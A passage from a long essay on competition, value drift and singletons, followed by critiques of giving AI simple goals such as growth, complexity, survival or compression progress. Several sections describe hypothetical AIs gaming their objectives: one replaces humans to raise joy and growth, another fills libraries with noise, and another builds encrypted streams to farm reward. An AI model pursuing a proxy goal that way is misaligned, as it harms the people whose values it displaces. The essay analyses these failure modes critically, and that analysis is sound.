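Bostrom admitted that this might not work, because modules might have to fit each other so closely that the most efficient package is about as large as a human mind. But he saw no strong reason to expect this, since our kind of mind suits brains that can't copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data, and uploads would not have those limits.

He had no objection to machines replacing flesh, as long as the machines were conscious and their welfare mattered. But we usually value a corporation only for what it does for people, and we close it without remorse when it stops being useful. A world containing only such organisations could be very rich but have nobody to benefit. The scenario assumes that a mind can lose consciousness and still do the work. If any mind capable of modelling itself is conscious, as Carlsmith thought possible, outsourcing might change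 who is conscious without eliminating consciousness.

In the second scenario the workers stay conscious, but humour, love, games, dancing and parenthood no longer help anyone compete. Bostrom imagined endless drab work aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic measure.

Uploaded workers might not mind working constantly and never seeing their families again. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, Bostrom (2014) warned readers not to assume that these workers would hate such a life just because most of us would. An employer who can choose which minds to copy may well choose ones that love the job, like the mind Sandberg imagined that happily catalogues every star in the galaxy. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could welcome a world full of accountants who love their work. Calling that world impoverished, as Bostrom did in 2004, requires believing that love and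 play matter for more than the pleasure they bring.

### Why present comfort is a poor guide

Most people today spend a lot of time on things that don't help them compete, but Bostrom thought this might be temporary. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever they let him. Few men do, because evolution left people with a desire for sex and a love of children, but little interest in how many descendants they have. Human motives are therefore out of equilibrium with modern conditions. If technology and society stood still, selection would slowly restore equilibrium, perhaps by spreading an instinctive dislike of birth control or a culture that forbids it. Bostrom mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group opposed to birth control, whose women had nine children on average.

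Average income can rise only while the economy grows faster than the population. That has been possible partly because humans take so long to produce and raise children. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would be an adult. If the number of uploads doubled every month and the economy doubled every year, then after one year 4,096 times as many uploads would share twice as much income, and average income would fall to about 1/2,000 of its earlier level. Bostrom thought the population might double in days. A government that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall until few uploads could afford to make another copy.

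Bostrom was sceptical of the idea that art and play would survive because they are good advertisements. The idea is that only a healthy peacock can grow an enormous tail, and only someone with energy to spare can write poetry and throw parties. But much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads do not need mates to reproduce. Better ways to prove one's qualities may also replace display, much as lenders today look at an applicant's bank statements and ignore their watch. In future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. Besides, many extravagant displays are not worth preserving, such as the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival Kwakiutl chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth.

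This removes several reasons for thinking the two scenarios impossible, but it doesn't make them likely. Bostrom said that we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that evolution is heading toward them.

### Changing what pays

If competition is heading somewhere bad, people could try to prevent ruthlessly efficient types from arising. Error correction would stop accidental mutations, but minds also change as they learn. Some people, such as Sebastian Hagen on SL4, already like the idea of becoming all-work minds, and Bostrom saw no way to remove such people from the population that was both practical and ethical.

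Bostrom preferred to change which types are fit. Fitness depends on laws and customs as well as on the natural environment, so a society can alter it. Banning outsourcing would lose its benefits, but a government could tax it and use the money to subsidise the conscious, playful agents he called eudaemonic. If two groups of equal size grow by 5 and 4 per cent each period, and the government moves half a percentage point of growth from the faster group to the slower one, both grow by 4.5 per cent and keep their shares. Bostrom did not think of this as helping the weak, since a society's rules partly determine who is strong. He also did not want to eliminate the efficient types. Unconscious robots that owned property might make the eudaemonic agents richer while reducing their share of total wealth.

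An economist might ask why anyone needs a tax. People who value play can spend their own money on it, just as people today decide how much to consume and how much to invest. Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that markets would be enough:

- Property rights may fail. Powerful competitors could rob the eudaemonic agents, openly or by getting governments to pass unfair laws, and nobody yet owns the unclaimed parts of space.
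- Values may change. If eudaemonic agents or their children occasionally lose interest in play, and fewer agents change in the other direction, the group dwindles.
- People may leave the cost to others. Suppose a million people would each pay 100 coins to ensure that playful minds exist in the far future, and that it would cost only ten coins each. All of them would gain if everyone paid. But one person's ten coins make almost no difference, so each keeps the money and the playful minds disappear.

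The last problem remains even if everyone is honest and nobody's values change. It does not affect people who care only about their own play, since they get the play they spend their resources on.

A single country could not solve these problems. If its taxes and subsidies held everyone's growth at 4.5 per cent per period, while a rival that started at the same size let its most efficient types grow at 5 per cent, the rival would be about 11 times as large after 500 periods. Selection would act between the two countries instead of within the first. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution, because it would have no competitors.

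*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) counts many arrangements as singletons. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligence that nobody could overthrow would all qualify. Even a moral code might qualify, if its followers treated each other so much better than outsiders that everyone had reason to adopt it. A singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes, but it could otherwise leave people alone. This broad definition makes it less frightening to conclude that only a singleton can solve the whole world's coordination problems. It also makes the conclusion less informative, because if every arrangement that can solve those problems counts as a singleton, the conclusion is almost true by definition. People would still need to know which kinds of singleton they could create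 and accept.

Bostrom admitted that a singleton would stake everyone's future on a single world order. When a country ruins its economy today, others overtake it, some of its people leave, and the rest can see from its neighbours that life could be better. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because it would have no neighbours. He ended the 2004 essay by warning that trying to create a singleton could lead to permanent worldwide oppression, and he treated what to do now as a separate question.

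### The fish farmers

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularized the worry in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch was an ancient god to whom people were said to sacrifice their children. Alexander used the name for situations in which competitors give up something they value to get ahead, everyone else has to copy them, and nobody ends up better off.

In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each farm without a filter pollutes the water enough to cost every farm a dollar a month. A filter costs 300 dollars a month to run, so each farmer pays 300 dollars if everyone runs one and loses 1,000 if nobody does. But any farmer who switches off the filter saves 300 dollars and loses only one more dollar to pollution. All the farmers therefore have a reason to switch theirs off, and they all end up worse off.

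Alexander feared that competition would eventually force our descendants to give up everything they value to survive. He knew that authority is also dangerous, and described a trade-off between "discoordination and tyranny" in a passage reproduced in *Notes From Moloch*. He hoped for a superintelligence that would tend the world like a gardener, according to human values.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that 95 per cent selfish would be more realistic. Suppose this means that a farmer values a neighbour's dollar at five cents of his own. He then counts the damage from his pollution as about 51 dollars, so he would run a filter that costs 50 but not one that costs 300. A little kindness therefore solves some of these problems but not others. And if farmers who pay for filters earn less and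 go out of business more often, kind farmers may become rarer.

### Hanson's case for letting competition run

Hanson replied on his blog several years later, after the philosopher Agnes Callard asked what he thought of Alexander's essay. He took Moloch to mean competition, or at least the bad kind. Some readers told him that Alexander had meant only that bad equilibria are bad. Hanson answered that this claim expressed a mood and did not support Alexander's remedy.

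Hanson started from gratitude. The universe looks almost entirely dead, and he estimated that a planet with human-level minds occurs about once per million galaxies. Natural selection produced our minds and preferences. Some preferences are robust, such as wanting to be rich and respected. Others are less robust but deeply embedded, such as a liking for certain body shapes, and some vary by culture, such as which achievements impress us. Hanson was glad that he suited his world well enough to get what he wanted quite often. He accepted that his descendants would have to compete, and that evolution would change them, "including as needed their values".

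Hanson agreed that if people could easily and reliably create a god to manage a utopia, maybe they should. But he understood Alexander's plan as getting a weak AI's design right in advance, then making it grow suddenly until it ruled the galaxy. He would take that gamble only if he were quite sure that every alternative led to almost no value. The choice depends on both how dangerous the AI is and how bad competition would be. If the AI has a 20 per cent chance of producing a future worth 100, and otherwise produces nothing, its expected value is 20, so letting competition run is better if it leads to a future worth more than 20 on average.

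Hanson thought competition wasn't nearly as bad as Alexander feared. He saw no good reason to think it more likely than an AI god to wipe out life, or creatures who value their experiences. He also pointed out that living things have competed for four billion years, and animals with brains for at least half a billion, and that about a hundred billion humans have lived. He believed that the lives of creatures with brains had been worth living on average, so competition had clearly not destroyed all value so far.

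Global government worried Hanson more. Organisations decay as they age, and he called competition at the largest scale "our only robust solution to system rot and suicide". A decaying firm loses customers to its rivals, but a world government has no rivals. Hanson also feared that central rulers would forbid people to settle distant places because the settlers would be hard to control. Bostrom had lent this fear some support by suggesting in a note that a singleton could postpone widespread space colonisation until it had the technology to guarantee its own stability. If it never felt secure enough, it might postpone colonisation forever.

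Hanson's alternative was innovation. He thought that most problems already have plausible solutions, and that these usually need to be tested on a small scale, where success makes it easier to persuade others. This could work well for the fish farmers, who might copy a scheme that succeeded on a smaller lake. Bostrom's tax would be harder to spread this way, because a small country that tried it might be happier but would still fall behind its untaxed neighbours. If they noticed only that it had fallen behind, the trial would discourage them from adopting the tax.

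### What the record can show

Bostrom's observation selection effect weakens only part of Hanson's argument. Anyone who can look back at history must belong to a line of life that survived, so our survival is poor evidence that competition is safe. The effect does not weaken evidence from the quality of past lives, because intelligent observers could also have come from a history that was mostly miserable. If the lives of humans and other animals were good on average, that counts in favour of competition.

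Many animals produce thousands of young, nearly all of which die soon after hatching. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Brian Tomasik (2013) called Darwinian competition the ultimate cause of all the world's suffering. He was somewhat more hopeful about a future without it, but he did not expect suffering to end, because a central power might run simulations of evolution, with all the misery that involves, and minds may need to suffer to learn quickly.

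Humans also seem to have lived best when competition was weakest. Hanson calls the present a "dreamtime" in which we are unusually rich. Bostrom attributed our wealth to population growing more slowly than the economy, because most people don't try to have as many children as they can. Hanson expects our descendants to value reproduction directly. If they do, and they can copy themselves, the last two centuries may be a poor guide to how well they will live.

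Alexander, who has argued with Hanson about this, thinks that brutal competition among creatures that could copy their minds at will and edit their own desires would strip away love, family, art and hobbies. Four billion years of evolution can't settle the question, because no animal so far has been able to copy its mind or to remove a desire, such as its love of its children, in order to work longer hours.

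Hanson's evidence about government has a similar gap, since nobody has ever governed the whole world. In *Our Eight Great Contests*, Hanson observes that the empires of the farming era consistently fell, apparently often because their norms decayed from within. That is a good reason to worry about decay, but those empires also had enemies. We don't know whether the same decay would have destroyed an empire without enemies, or whether that empire would have survived in poor condition for a very long time.

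History also raises problems for the other side. The change from foraging to farming supports the claim that competition can make life worse for thousands of years, but farming also led to cities, science and wealth. Bostrom warned readers not to assume that good trends will continue, but he relied on a trend himself. Humans have organised themselves in bands, then chiefdoms, city-states and nations, and he thought a singleton would be the logical next step if this continued. Assadi accepts the trend but points out that every period so far has had many competing powers.

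History therefore gives Hanson reasonable support for the claim that competition among creatures like us doesn't quickly destroy everything good. It provides much less evidence about competition among minds that can redesign themselves, and no direct evidence about how a world government would turn out.

### Which values have to last?

Hanson expected Alexander to object that creatures have mostly got what they wanted because selection changed their wants to suit their world. Alexander wants our descendants to fulfil the values we have now. Hanson asked what that could mean, since taken literally it would forbid them to change their tastes in music, films or clothes. He supposed that Alexander meant something more abstract than a musical style, though less abstract than a wish to reproduce. But Alexander hadn't said how abstract, and Hanson did not see why everyone else should care about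 the level Alexander chose.

Hanson gave the example of a future in which most of our descendants communicate by text and stop using speech. They may then lose interest in music, and only the few who still pay attention to sound will care about it. They will have other arts, some made of text. Hanson didn't find this terrible, and certainly not worth risking everything to prevent.

The colonists described earlier, whose music-loving members were outbred, also ended up with little music. But nothing had to replace it there, whereas Hanson's text-users still have arts that they love. Whether either story describes a loss depends on what people think has to last:

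| What has to last | A change this allows | A change this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Today's musical styles | new instruments that play them | new styles |
| Music | new styles | art made only of text |
| Activities enjoyed for their own sake | art made only of text | all work and no play |
| Conscious lives worth living | joyful work without play | a world of unconscious modules |
| Reproduction | a world of unconscious modules that copy themselves | extinction |

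Bostrom gave a fairly definite answer to Hanson's question. His eudaemonic agents keep consciousness and activities enjoyed for their own sake, but he did not require them to keep our songs. People can also give reasons for choosing one row of the table over another. Someone who is sad about the end of music can ask whether they would still be sad if people had something else they loved as much. If they wouldn't be, they don't need music in particular to last.

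Hanson also relies on one of these rows. When he defended competition, he said past lives had been worth living and compared the chances that creatures who value their experiences would die out. If competition produced descendants who multiplied without feeling anything, it would fail by that standard. So he and Bostrom seem to disagree less about what is valuable than about how likely competition is to destroy it.

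He said that he accepted "modest" value drift, but he predicted that, fairly soon on evolutionary timescales, our descendants will directly and abstractly value reproduction and then never need to change their values again. That sounds like a large change. It could be harmless, since a person who cares mainly about money can still enjoy lunch. But our descendants would keep the capacity to enjoy lunch only if it helped them reproduce, or at least didn't get in the way, which Bostrom doubted.

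### When Hanson began to worry about values

Hanson himself later became alarmed about changing values. According to *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, he told an audience in 2024 that he was scared because cultural drift was "a really big fundamental problem".

Hanson explained the idea to the interviewer Ivan in *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*. Cultures evolve somewhat as species do. Some ways of life help a culture survive and grow, and cultures that move too far from them shrink or die. Selection can keep cultures close to these ways of life if there are many cultures, failure has serious consequences, the environment changes slowly, and the cultures themselves don't change too fast. In 1700 the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, each with perhaps a thousand people. They were conservative, the world economy took about a thousand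 years to double, and a village with harmful customs soon disappeared.

Governments then merged the villages into a few hundred national cultures, and in the past century the world's elites have come to share much the same outlook. The economy now doubles in less than twenty years, activists push for rapid changes in values, and wealth and peace keep unfit cultures alive. Hanson's main evidence that something has gone wrong is falling birth rates. He thinks a shrinking population would eventually halt innovation.

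Having many separate cultures can make it less likely that all of them will fail. Suppose a culture has a 1 per cent chance of going fatally wrong in any century. A single world culture has only a 37 per cent chance of surviving for 100 centuries. If there are 100 separate cultures and neighbours resettle the land of any that fail, they will almost certainly not all fail in the same century. The calculation assumes that they fail independently, which would not be true if they all had the same dangerous technology.

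Hanson still favors competition as much as he did before, but he is no longer confident that enough of it is going on. In his reply to Alexander, he accepted change brought about by competition. By drift he means change that selection does not constrain, so his concern about it does not reverse his earlier position.

Hanson's practical advice has changed more. He used to be content to let our descendants compete, but now thinks people must deliberately repair the process. He warns that our civilisations may keep rising and falling indefinitely unless we find new ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". He has also become a little more hopeful that AI or uploads could help if they arrive before our civilisation falls. He now thinks the default course is bad, whereas Bostrom treated this only as a possibility. As a remedy, Bostrom would protect some values from selection,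 while Hanson would expose more values to it.

By Hanson's own account, villages in 1700 lived near the edge of survival and often suffered war, plague and famine. Those disasters kept their cultures adaptive. A process can therefore work very well in his sense and still be dreadful for almost everyone involved.

Some of his critics also doubt that selection has weakened. When people got most of their ideas from their families, an idea that led them to have no children would soon die out. Now people get most of their ideas from strangers, so an idea can spread widely even if those who hold it have few children, much as a virus can spread while harming its hosts. On this account, competition is as fierce as ever, but it is now between ideas, which are spreading at the expense of human families. Anyone who trusts competition would then have to say which competitors they want to win.

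Hanson usually answers people who care about things other than adaptation by saying that cultures which fail to adapt don't last, so anyone with long-term goals has to care about it. This makes adaptation a means to an end, like growth in Moravec's argument about viruses and asteroids. One reader replied that if freedom and tolerance were certain to lose in the end, it would be better to live by them for a while than to last longer with bad values. Hanson is right that nobody can enjoy freedom after their culture has died out, but his argument gives that reader no reason to want a culture to survive once it has given up everything the reader cared about.

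### Could humanity choose its future?

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He doesn't assume that such a future would be bad. Not all competition counts. If people set up a market to get cheaper bread, the bakers' rivalry is part of a future that people chose. This allows a compromise in which a common authority sets the rules and competition determines much of the outcome. Bostrom similarly suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies, which would reduce the danger of stagnation. But if the authority itself decayed, the societies under it might have no power to replace it.

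In the earlier example, there was at least a one in eight chance that the world would have none of Assadi's three safeguards: a world government, strong coordination and a strong advantage for defenders. That figure applies only if humanity is still in control when the question arises. If there is a 20 per cent chance that people die out or lose control to AI first, the minimum falls to one in ten.

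A world government might come about by agreement or by conquest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1 per cent of the world economy to about 15 per cent. A similar jump by a country that already had 15 per cent might take it to about 95 per cent, which could be enough to dominate everyone else. The government would also have to last, because if it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the future.

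Coordination doesn't always require a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, agreed to limit the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. They drew lots, and each boat moved along by one place every day, so that everyone had a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves, and they escaped the kind of trap that caught Alexander's fish farmers.

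Countries find this harder, partly because they can't watch each other so easily. A government may be unable to prove how strong it is without revealing secrets that would make it weaker. It also can't easily bind its successors. Suppose two countries agree that one would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed land to avoid fighting. That country can then use the land to grow stronger and demand the rest. Assadi suggests that countries could deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it.

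Such machines would be only as trustworthy as the people who built them. In 2015 a programming contest asked for code that looked legitimate but would falsify the results of a nuclear warhead inspection. The winner wrote a program that could identify an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could have used it to get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

A defensive advantage can protect a way of life from competitors, as it did for the Andaman Islanders. Farmers took over most of the good land on the major continents, but for a long time they couldn't reach the remotest islands, where people went on hunting and gathering. Settlers in distant galaxies might one day be just as safe, but they would have to be patient enough to compete hard until then, and someone else might get there first.

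Assadi is cautious about attempting any of this. If competition has shaped history as much as he suspects, it may also defeat our plans to control it. A world government could become a tyranny, and he quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Its subjects would also have no freer country to look to as an example. He thinks better coordination between separate powers may be more promising. That seems right, because the fishers of Alanya could abandon their scheme if it went wrong, but people might not be able to abandon a world government.

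### Values and competition may never separate

Assadi also explains how advanced AI might let people make their values permanent. AI systems need not age or die, they can correct errors in their own memories, and people could restore an earlier copy if a system's goals changed. Someone with such systems could pursue the same ends for millions of years. The winners' values would then no longer depend on what had helped them win.

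Tomasik discusses Paul Christiano's argument that selection favours those who care about the distant future, because patient investors end up with more money and people who care about later generations may have more children. Tomasik replies that selfish people can also be patient, especially if they expect to live for billions of years, so selection for patience would not necessarily favour kind people.

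Patient people may also be unable to keep their values without falling behind. To stay competitive, they must keep creating more capable successors and check that each new generation still shares their aims. Rivals who don't care what their successors want can skip the check. Suppose two groups start with equal resources, and each new design doubles a group's resources. The careless group needs ten months for each design, and the careful group needs eleven. After 1,100 months, or about 92 years, the careless group has doubled its resources 110 times and the careful group 100 times, so the careless group has 1,024 times as much.

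One reply is that minds far more intelligent than ours could check a successor in almost no time, and might need to work out how only once. If checking took an extra minute instead of an extra month, the careless group would need millions of years to build up the same lead. But each new mind would be harder to check than the last, since it would be more capable and perhaps built in an unfamiliar way, so it is an open question whether the checkers would stay ahead.

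A group that ignores what its successors want may also soon have successors that share none of its traits, including its indifference to their values. Selection might therefore favour agents who pass on their values fairly well but not perfectly. One writer who made this argument thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that competition would go on shaping values indefinitely. If it did, the plan to expand first and enjoy the results later would fail, because those who reached the last galaxy would no longer want what their ancestors had wanted. An AI that wanted only paperclips would face the same difficulty. The writer guessed that a future run by minds whose values kept changing in this way would be about a tenth as good as one in which humans stayed in control, but still better than one full of paperclips.

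People alive now could still influence a future shaped by competition. Animals have competed fiercely for hundreds of millions of years yet still carry many features of their distant ancestors, because more than one way of life can succeed and each lineage has to start from what it already has. People's influence would be much like that of parents, who can't decide what their great-grandchildren will care about but have some say in how the next generation grows up.

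## Can growth, complexity or survival replace human values as an AI's goal?

People who build a superintelligence may have to write down something close to a full description of what it should want, and human values are numerous, hard to define and often at odds with each other. Several writers have therefore suggested giving an AI a simpler goal, such as growth, complexity or survival. The danger is that a superintelligence would look for whatever scores highest by the chosen measure, and might find things its designers had never imagined.

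### Joy, growth and choice

Ben Goertzel made the most developed proposal of this kind in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (February 2004), a few months before Yudkowsky published his plan for extrapolated volition. Goertzel asked which values should guide the universe after a Transcension, his term for an event in which technology changes the nature of life and mind.

Goertzel started with happiness as a goal. An AI that cared only about happiness might fill the universe with endless, uniform pleasure, while intelligence, life and everything else we know disappeared. He called this the "universal orgasm" problem. To avoid it, he added growth, which he defined as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. Unchanging pleasure adds no new patterns, so it would score badly on growth.

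Humans are far from perfectly happy, so an AI with only those two goals could increase both joy and growth by painlessly killing us and making better minds out of our matter. Goertzel therefore added a third goal, choice, because he thought sentient beings should be able to decide their own destiny, even if they prefer unhappiness or stagnation. He called the goal of maximising happiness, growth and choice the Principle of Voluntary Joyous Growth.

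Goertzel accepted that the AI would have to weigh happiness, growth and choice against each other when they conflict. Suppose it rates each future from 0 to 10 on each count. A future in which it leaves humanity alone gets 3 for happiness, 2 for growth and 10 for choice. A future in which it replaces us gets 9, 9 and 0. With equal weights, replacement wins by 18 to 15. If choice counts double, leaving us alone wins by 25 to 18. Our safety would therefore depend on the weights, which the principle doesn't specify. Goertzel also said that free choice was not an absolute commandment, and that when two beings want incompatible things, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth. Under that rule, humans could lose a dispute over sunlight to a happier and faster-growing mind.

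Goertzel considered a version that puts choice first and uses the other two goals only to settle conflicts. He liked it less because everyone might choose to play video games alone in private simulations forever, and the AI would have no reason to object. Growth evidently mattered to him for its own sake. Philip Sutton, who had read a draft, pointed out that the proposal gave no value to preserving what already exists. Goertzel replied that he was fond of his family, his Jimi Hendrix CDs and Saturday mornings in bed, but saw no intrinsic value in maintaining the past. He hoped there would be room for both old and new patterns, but he would choose growth if the universe ever filled up.

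One of Goertzel's two main reasons for preferring abstract principles to detailed human values was that he thought most people were wrong about important things. Most people believe in God and consider this belief good, so an AI based on what humans wish they were would probably share it, but Goertzel thought the belief did more harm than good. He argued that asking what wiser humans would want doesn't solve the problem until somebody defines "wiser".

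The other, technical reason was that an AI that keeps rewriting itself might lose its original goals. Goertzel expected a rule such as "Don't kill humans", or the whole complicated mix of human moral intuitions, to disappear after enough rewriting, while general goals such as joy, growth and choice might last. He called this a bet, to be settled by experiments on simple self-modifying systems that did not yet exist.

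But a principle can be short in English and very long in any form that a machine could use. "Happiness" is one word, yet the AI would need some way to tell a happy person from a recording of laughter. *Complexity of value*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that many of the terms on Frankena's list of good things probably have no simple definition that separates the valuable forms from the worthless ones. If that is right, Goertzel's three principles are about as untidy as the human values they were meant to replace, once their terms are defined. A goal can also last through many rewrites without being good. Goertzel himself thought a lust for power would be simple and abstract enough to last.

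Goertzel also argued that joy, growth and choice are "attractors", patterns that many different systems tend to settle into. He thought that, other things being equal, principles are better if they harmonise with the way the universe already develops. But in 1996 he had told Tim Freeman to define "good" without relying on what a society settles into, and that sound advice also applies to Goertzel's own theory.

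### Good is what is left

In *Benevolence*, Stefan Pernar, who worked in corporate security for Siemens in China, tried to avoid listing good things by defining good as whatever survives natural selection. He argued that food tastes good to us because people who didn't enjoy overeating when they had the chance didn't survive the winter after a bad harvest. He thought moral beliefs were similar. People believe very different things depending on where and when they were born, and the beliefs we see around us are the ones that haven't gone extinct yet.

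If fitness defines what is good, nobody knows what is good until selection has finished. Pernar pointed out that cockroaches tolerate radiation better than humans do, so a nuclear war might show them to be fitter. An AI could only guess such outcomes in advance.

Pernar also worried that an AI told to do good might take this to mean increasing its own fitness, and convert all the matter and energy it could reach into computing hardware. Telling it to do good towards humanity would be no safer, since it might turn the solar system into computers to protect humanity from alien AIs. He therefore wanted the AI to treat each person as if they were already perfectly fit, and to shelter them from selection. But people would suffer if they could no longer grow, so he revised the goal again. In the final version, the AI would minimise involuntary suffering and ensure that people who accept suffering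 in order to grow get at least as much joy in return.

This goal is much kinder, but the kindness doesn't come from Pernar's definition of good. If good is whatever survives, then a solar system full of computers that outlasts everything else is good. His definition gave him no reason to prevent this, and he wanted to prevent it because he cared about people.

### Noise and bare replicators

Anders Sandberg, who considered complexity a fundamental good, thought it was too early to measure complexity numerically. But mathematicians have an exact measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. A million zeros and the first million digits of π both have very low complexity, because short programs can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have high complexity, because no program that prints them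 is much shorter than one containing the whole list.

Nearly every random string has close to the maximum Kolmogorov complexity, because there are too few short programs to print them all. There are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2^(*n*−10) programs that are more than ten bits shorter than *n* bits. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can have a description that saves more than ten bits. Ordinary software can compress an English book to about a third of its length, so an AI that wanted to maximise Kolmogorov complexity would increase a library's complexity by replacing every page with random letters.

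It would also place no value on thinking. Suppose a computer spends a century proving theorems without any random input. A short program could print all of its output by containing the computer's original instructions and running them again, so this measure values the century of mathematics less than a few minutes of coin tossing.

The online proposal *complexity based moral values*, which would base morality on complexity, says that neither random noise nor a very regular signal is complex in the ordinary sense, but admits that this may be hard to formalise. In one of its examples, an encrypted copy of Shakespeare looks like noise to anyone without the key, but we are willing to call it complex once somebody tells us what it is.

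The physicist Charles Bennett suggested a measure called logical depth, which is roughly how long the shortest program that produces an object takes to run. It excludes noise, so a record of coin tosses is as shallow as blank paper. Living things are deep because they are the product of a very long history, and an AI that valued depth might hesitate to destroy them. But it could keep a single record of us and then create more depth by running any long calculation, however pointless, and storing the answer. Other measures count only the structure that an observer with limited computing power could learn. These also exclude noise, but a vast collection of invented grammars for languages that nobody speaks could score very well.

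Simpler things best satisfy the goals of survival and reproduction. Suppose an AI controls a billion tonnes of matter and its goal is to make as many self-copying machines as possible. It can make a billion one-tonne machines that can play music, or two billion half-tonne machines that can't. It will choose the second, then keep removing things until it has the smallest thing that still counts as a self-copying machine. An AI whose goal was to make life last as long as possible might not need copying at all, since it could freeze some bacteria inside a well-guarded asteroid.

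Competition among living things has produced much more than bare replicators, because eyes and brains can help organisms survive and reproduce among rivals and predators. An AI that wants to maximise the number of surviving copies, and has already defeated its rivals, can protect the copies itself, so they no longer need eyes or brains. Someone may therefore trust a contest between many types of organism to produce interesting things and still have good reason to fear a single powerful agent with this goal. People who favour growth often confuse the two ideas.

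### Puzzles made in order to be solved

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber presented a cleverer measure, compression progress, at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The title of his talk called it the principle behind curiosity, creativity, art, science, music and humour. An attendee who wrote about the talk for Discover thought it was probably the best presentation there.

The idea starts from the link between understanding and compression. An astronomer who has recorded thousands of positions of a planet can replace most of them with a few numbers once she notices that its orbit is an ellipse. Looks, in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting*, gives the formula for the progress an agent makes between one moment and the next:

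progress = *C*(*p*(*t*), *h*) − *C*(*p*(*t* + 1), *h*)

Here *h* is everything the agent has experienced up to time *t* + 1, *p*(*t*) is its old method of compression, *p*(*t* + 1) is its new one, and *C* is the space needed to store the experience with a given method. If the old method needs 10,000 bits and the new one 7,000, the agent gets a reward of 3,000. It gets no reward for staring at a blank wall, which it can already compress, or at static, which it can never compress. It gets the most reward where there is something left to learn, and Schmidhuber thought that this explained much of what people find beautiful, interesting or funny.

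According to Yudkowsky's circle, Schmidhuber proposed this as the best and most moral goal for an AI. During the questions after the talk, Yudkowsky objected that an AI with this goal would do better to build devices that encrypt a very regular stream of ones and zeros with a randomly chosen secret key, then reveal the key.

Suppose such a device encrypts a billion zeros with a 256-bit key. Until the AI learns the key, it can't tell the result from noise and needs about a billion bits to store it. Afterwards it needs only the key and a short program. It has made almost a billion bits of progress but learned only that the data was encrypted zeros. A 300-page novel takes up about four million bits, so the AI could make no more progress than that even by understanding it perfectly. It would make as much progress on one encrypted stream as on 250 novels, and could then start again with a new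 key.

Steve Rayhawk made much the same objection in 2009, and Looks, a researcher at Google, worked out when it succeeds. If the agent's measure ignores how long a program takes to run, the trick fails, because the agent can describe the stream from the start with a short program that tries every key until one fits. It then gains nothing when it learns the key. Even if running time counts slightly, the gain may be small. But the trick does work on agents with limited computing power, which can't try every key, and Schmidhuber intended his principle for them.

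Looks proposed weighting the data by importance, so that progress on books and human faces would count but progress on encrypted zeros would not. He thought this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The weighting brings back the original problem, because deciding which data matter, and by how much, requires already knowing a great deal about what people value.

Looks also doubted that compression progress fully explained human taste. People tend to value a reward *r* that is *t* days away at roughly *r*/(1 + *t*). They therefore prefer 10 coins today to 15 tomorrow, which feel like only 7.5. Yet they prefer 15 coins in eleven days to 10 in ten days, since those feel like 1.25 and 0.91. For the same reason, they rush through pleasures they had planned to savour. Looks suggested that we most enjoy works that stop us from rushing, even if a more patient mind could get more out of something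 else.

### What Yudkowsky meant by fragile

*Value is Fragile* (Yudkowsky, 2009) had already given a general explanation of why simple goals go wrong. It argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that reliably inherit the details of human morality and "metamorals", the standards by which we revise our morality. It also argues that losing a single part of these can be enough to ruin the future.

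Yudkowsky's best-known example is boredom. A mind that has nearly all our values but doesn't mind repetition might find one wonderful experience and replay it until the end of time. He argued that intelligence alone wouldn't prevent this, because most minds would explore only for as long as it was useful and then stick to the best thing they had found.

A small calculation shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose a mind has a million days to live, and each day can either try a new experience or repeat an old one. New experiences are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points. Once it has found one worth 99.9, it loses about 50 points on average by exploring for another day. It has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding something better, which would be worth an extra 0.05 points a day on average. Over the remaining million or so days, that makes the expected gain about 50 points too,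 so it should stop exploring. On average it will explore for about 1,000 days and spend the other 999,000 repeating the best experience it found. Humans would hate this, because novelty is part of what we want and not only a way to find something good.

Other losses would be just as bad. A mind might want the feeling of discovery or friendship without caring whether it had discovered anything or helped a friend. Or it might make real discoveries without being conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he did not know whether an unconscious mind could do this. In 1997 he had experimented with an ethics in which new ideas were the basic good. By 2009 he thought that a universe needed novelty to be worth anything, but that many universes with plenty of novelty would still be worthless.

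Yudkowsky expected people to call this parochial and to argue that beings quite unlike us could fill the galaxy and find value in their own pursuits. He answered that such a galaxy would delight him, even if he could never understand what its inhabitants were doing, and that the future would look like this if things went right. But the wish for a strange and wonderful future is itself a human value. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips doesn't share it, and will choose whatever leads to the most paperclips. When people abandon an old moral rule, it is because they judge the new one better by some higher standard. If that standard disappears too, nothing makes the next change an improvement.

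This is a good reply to someone who says that we should give up control and trust the future to be interesting. But it doesn't show how much detail an AI would have to inherit, or that the detail could come only from deliberate inheritance.

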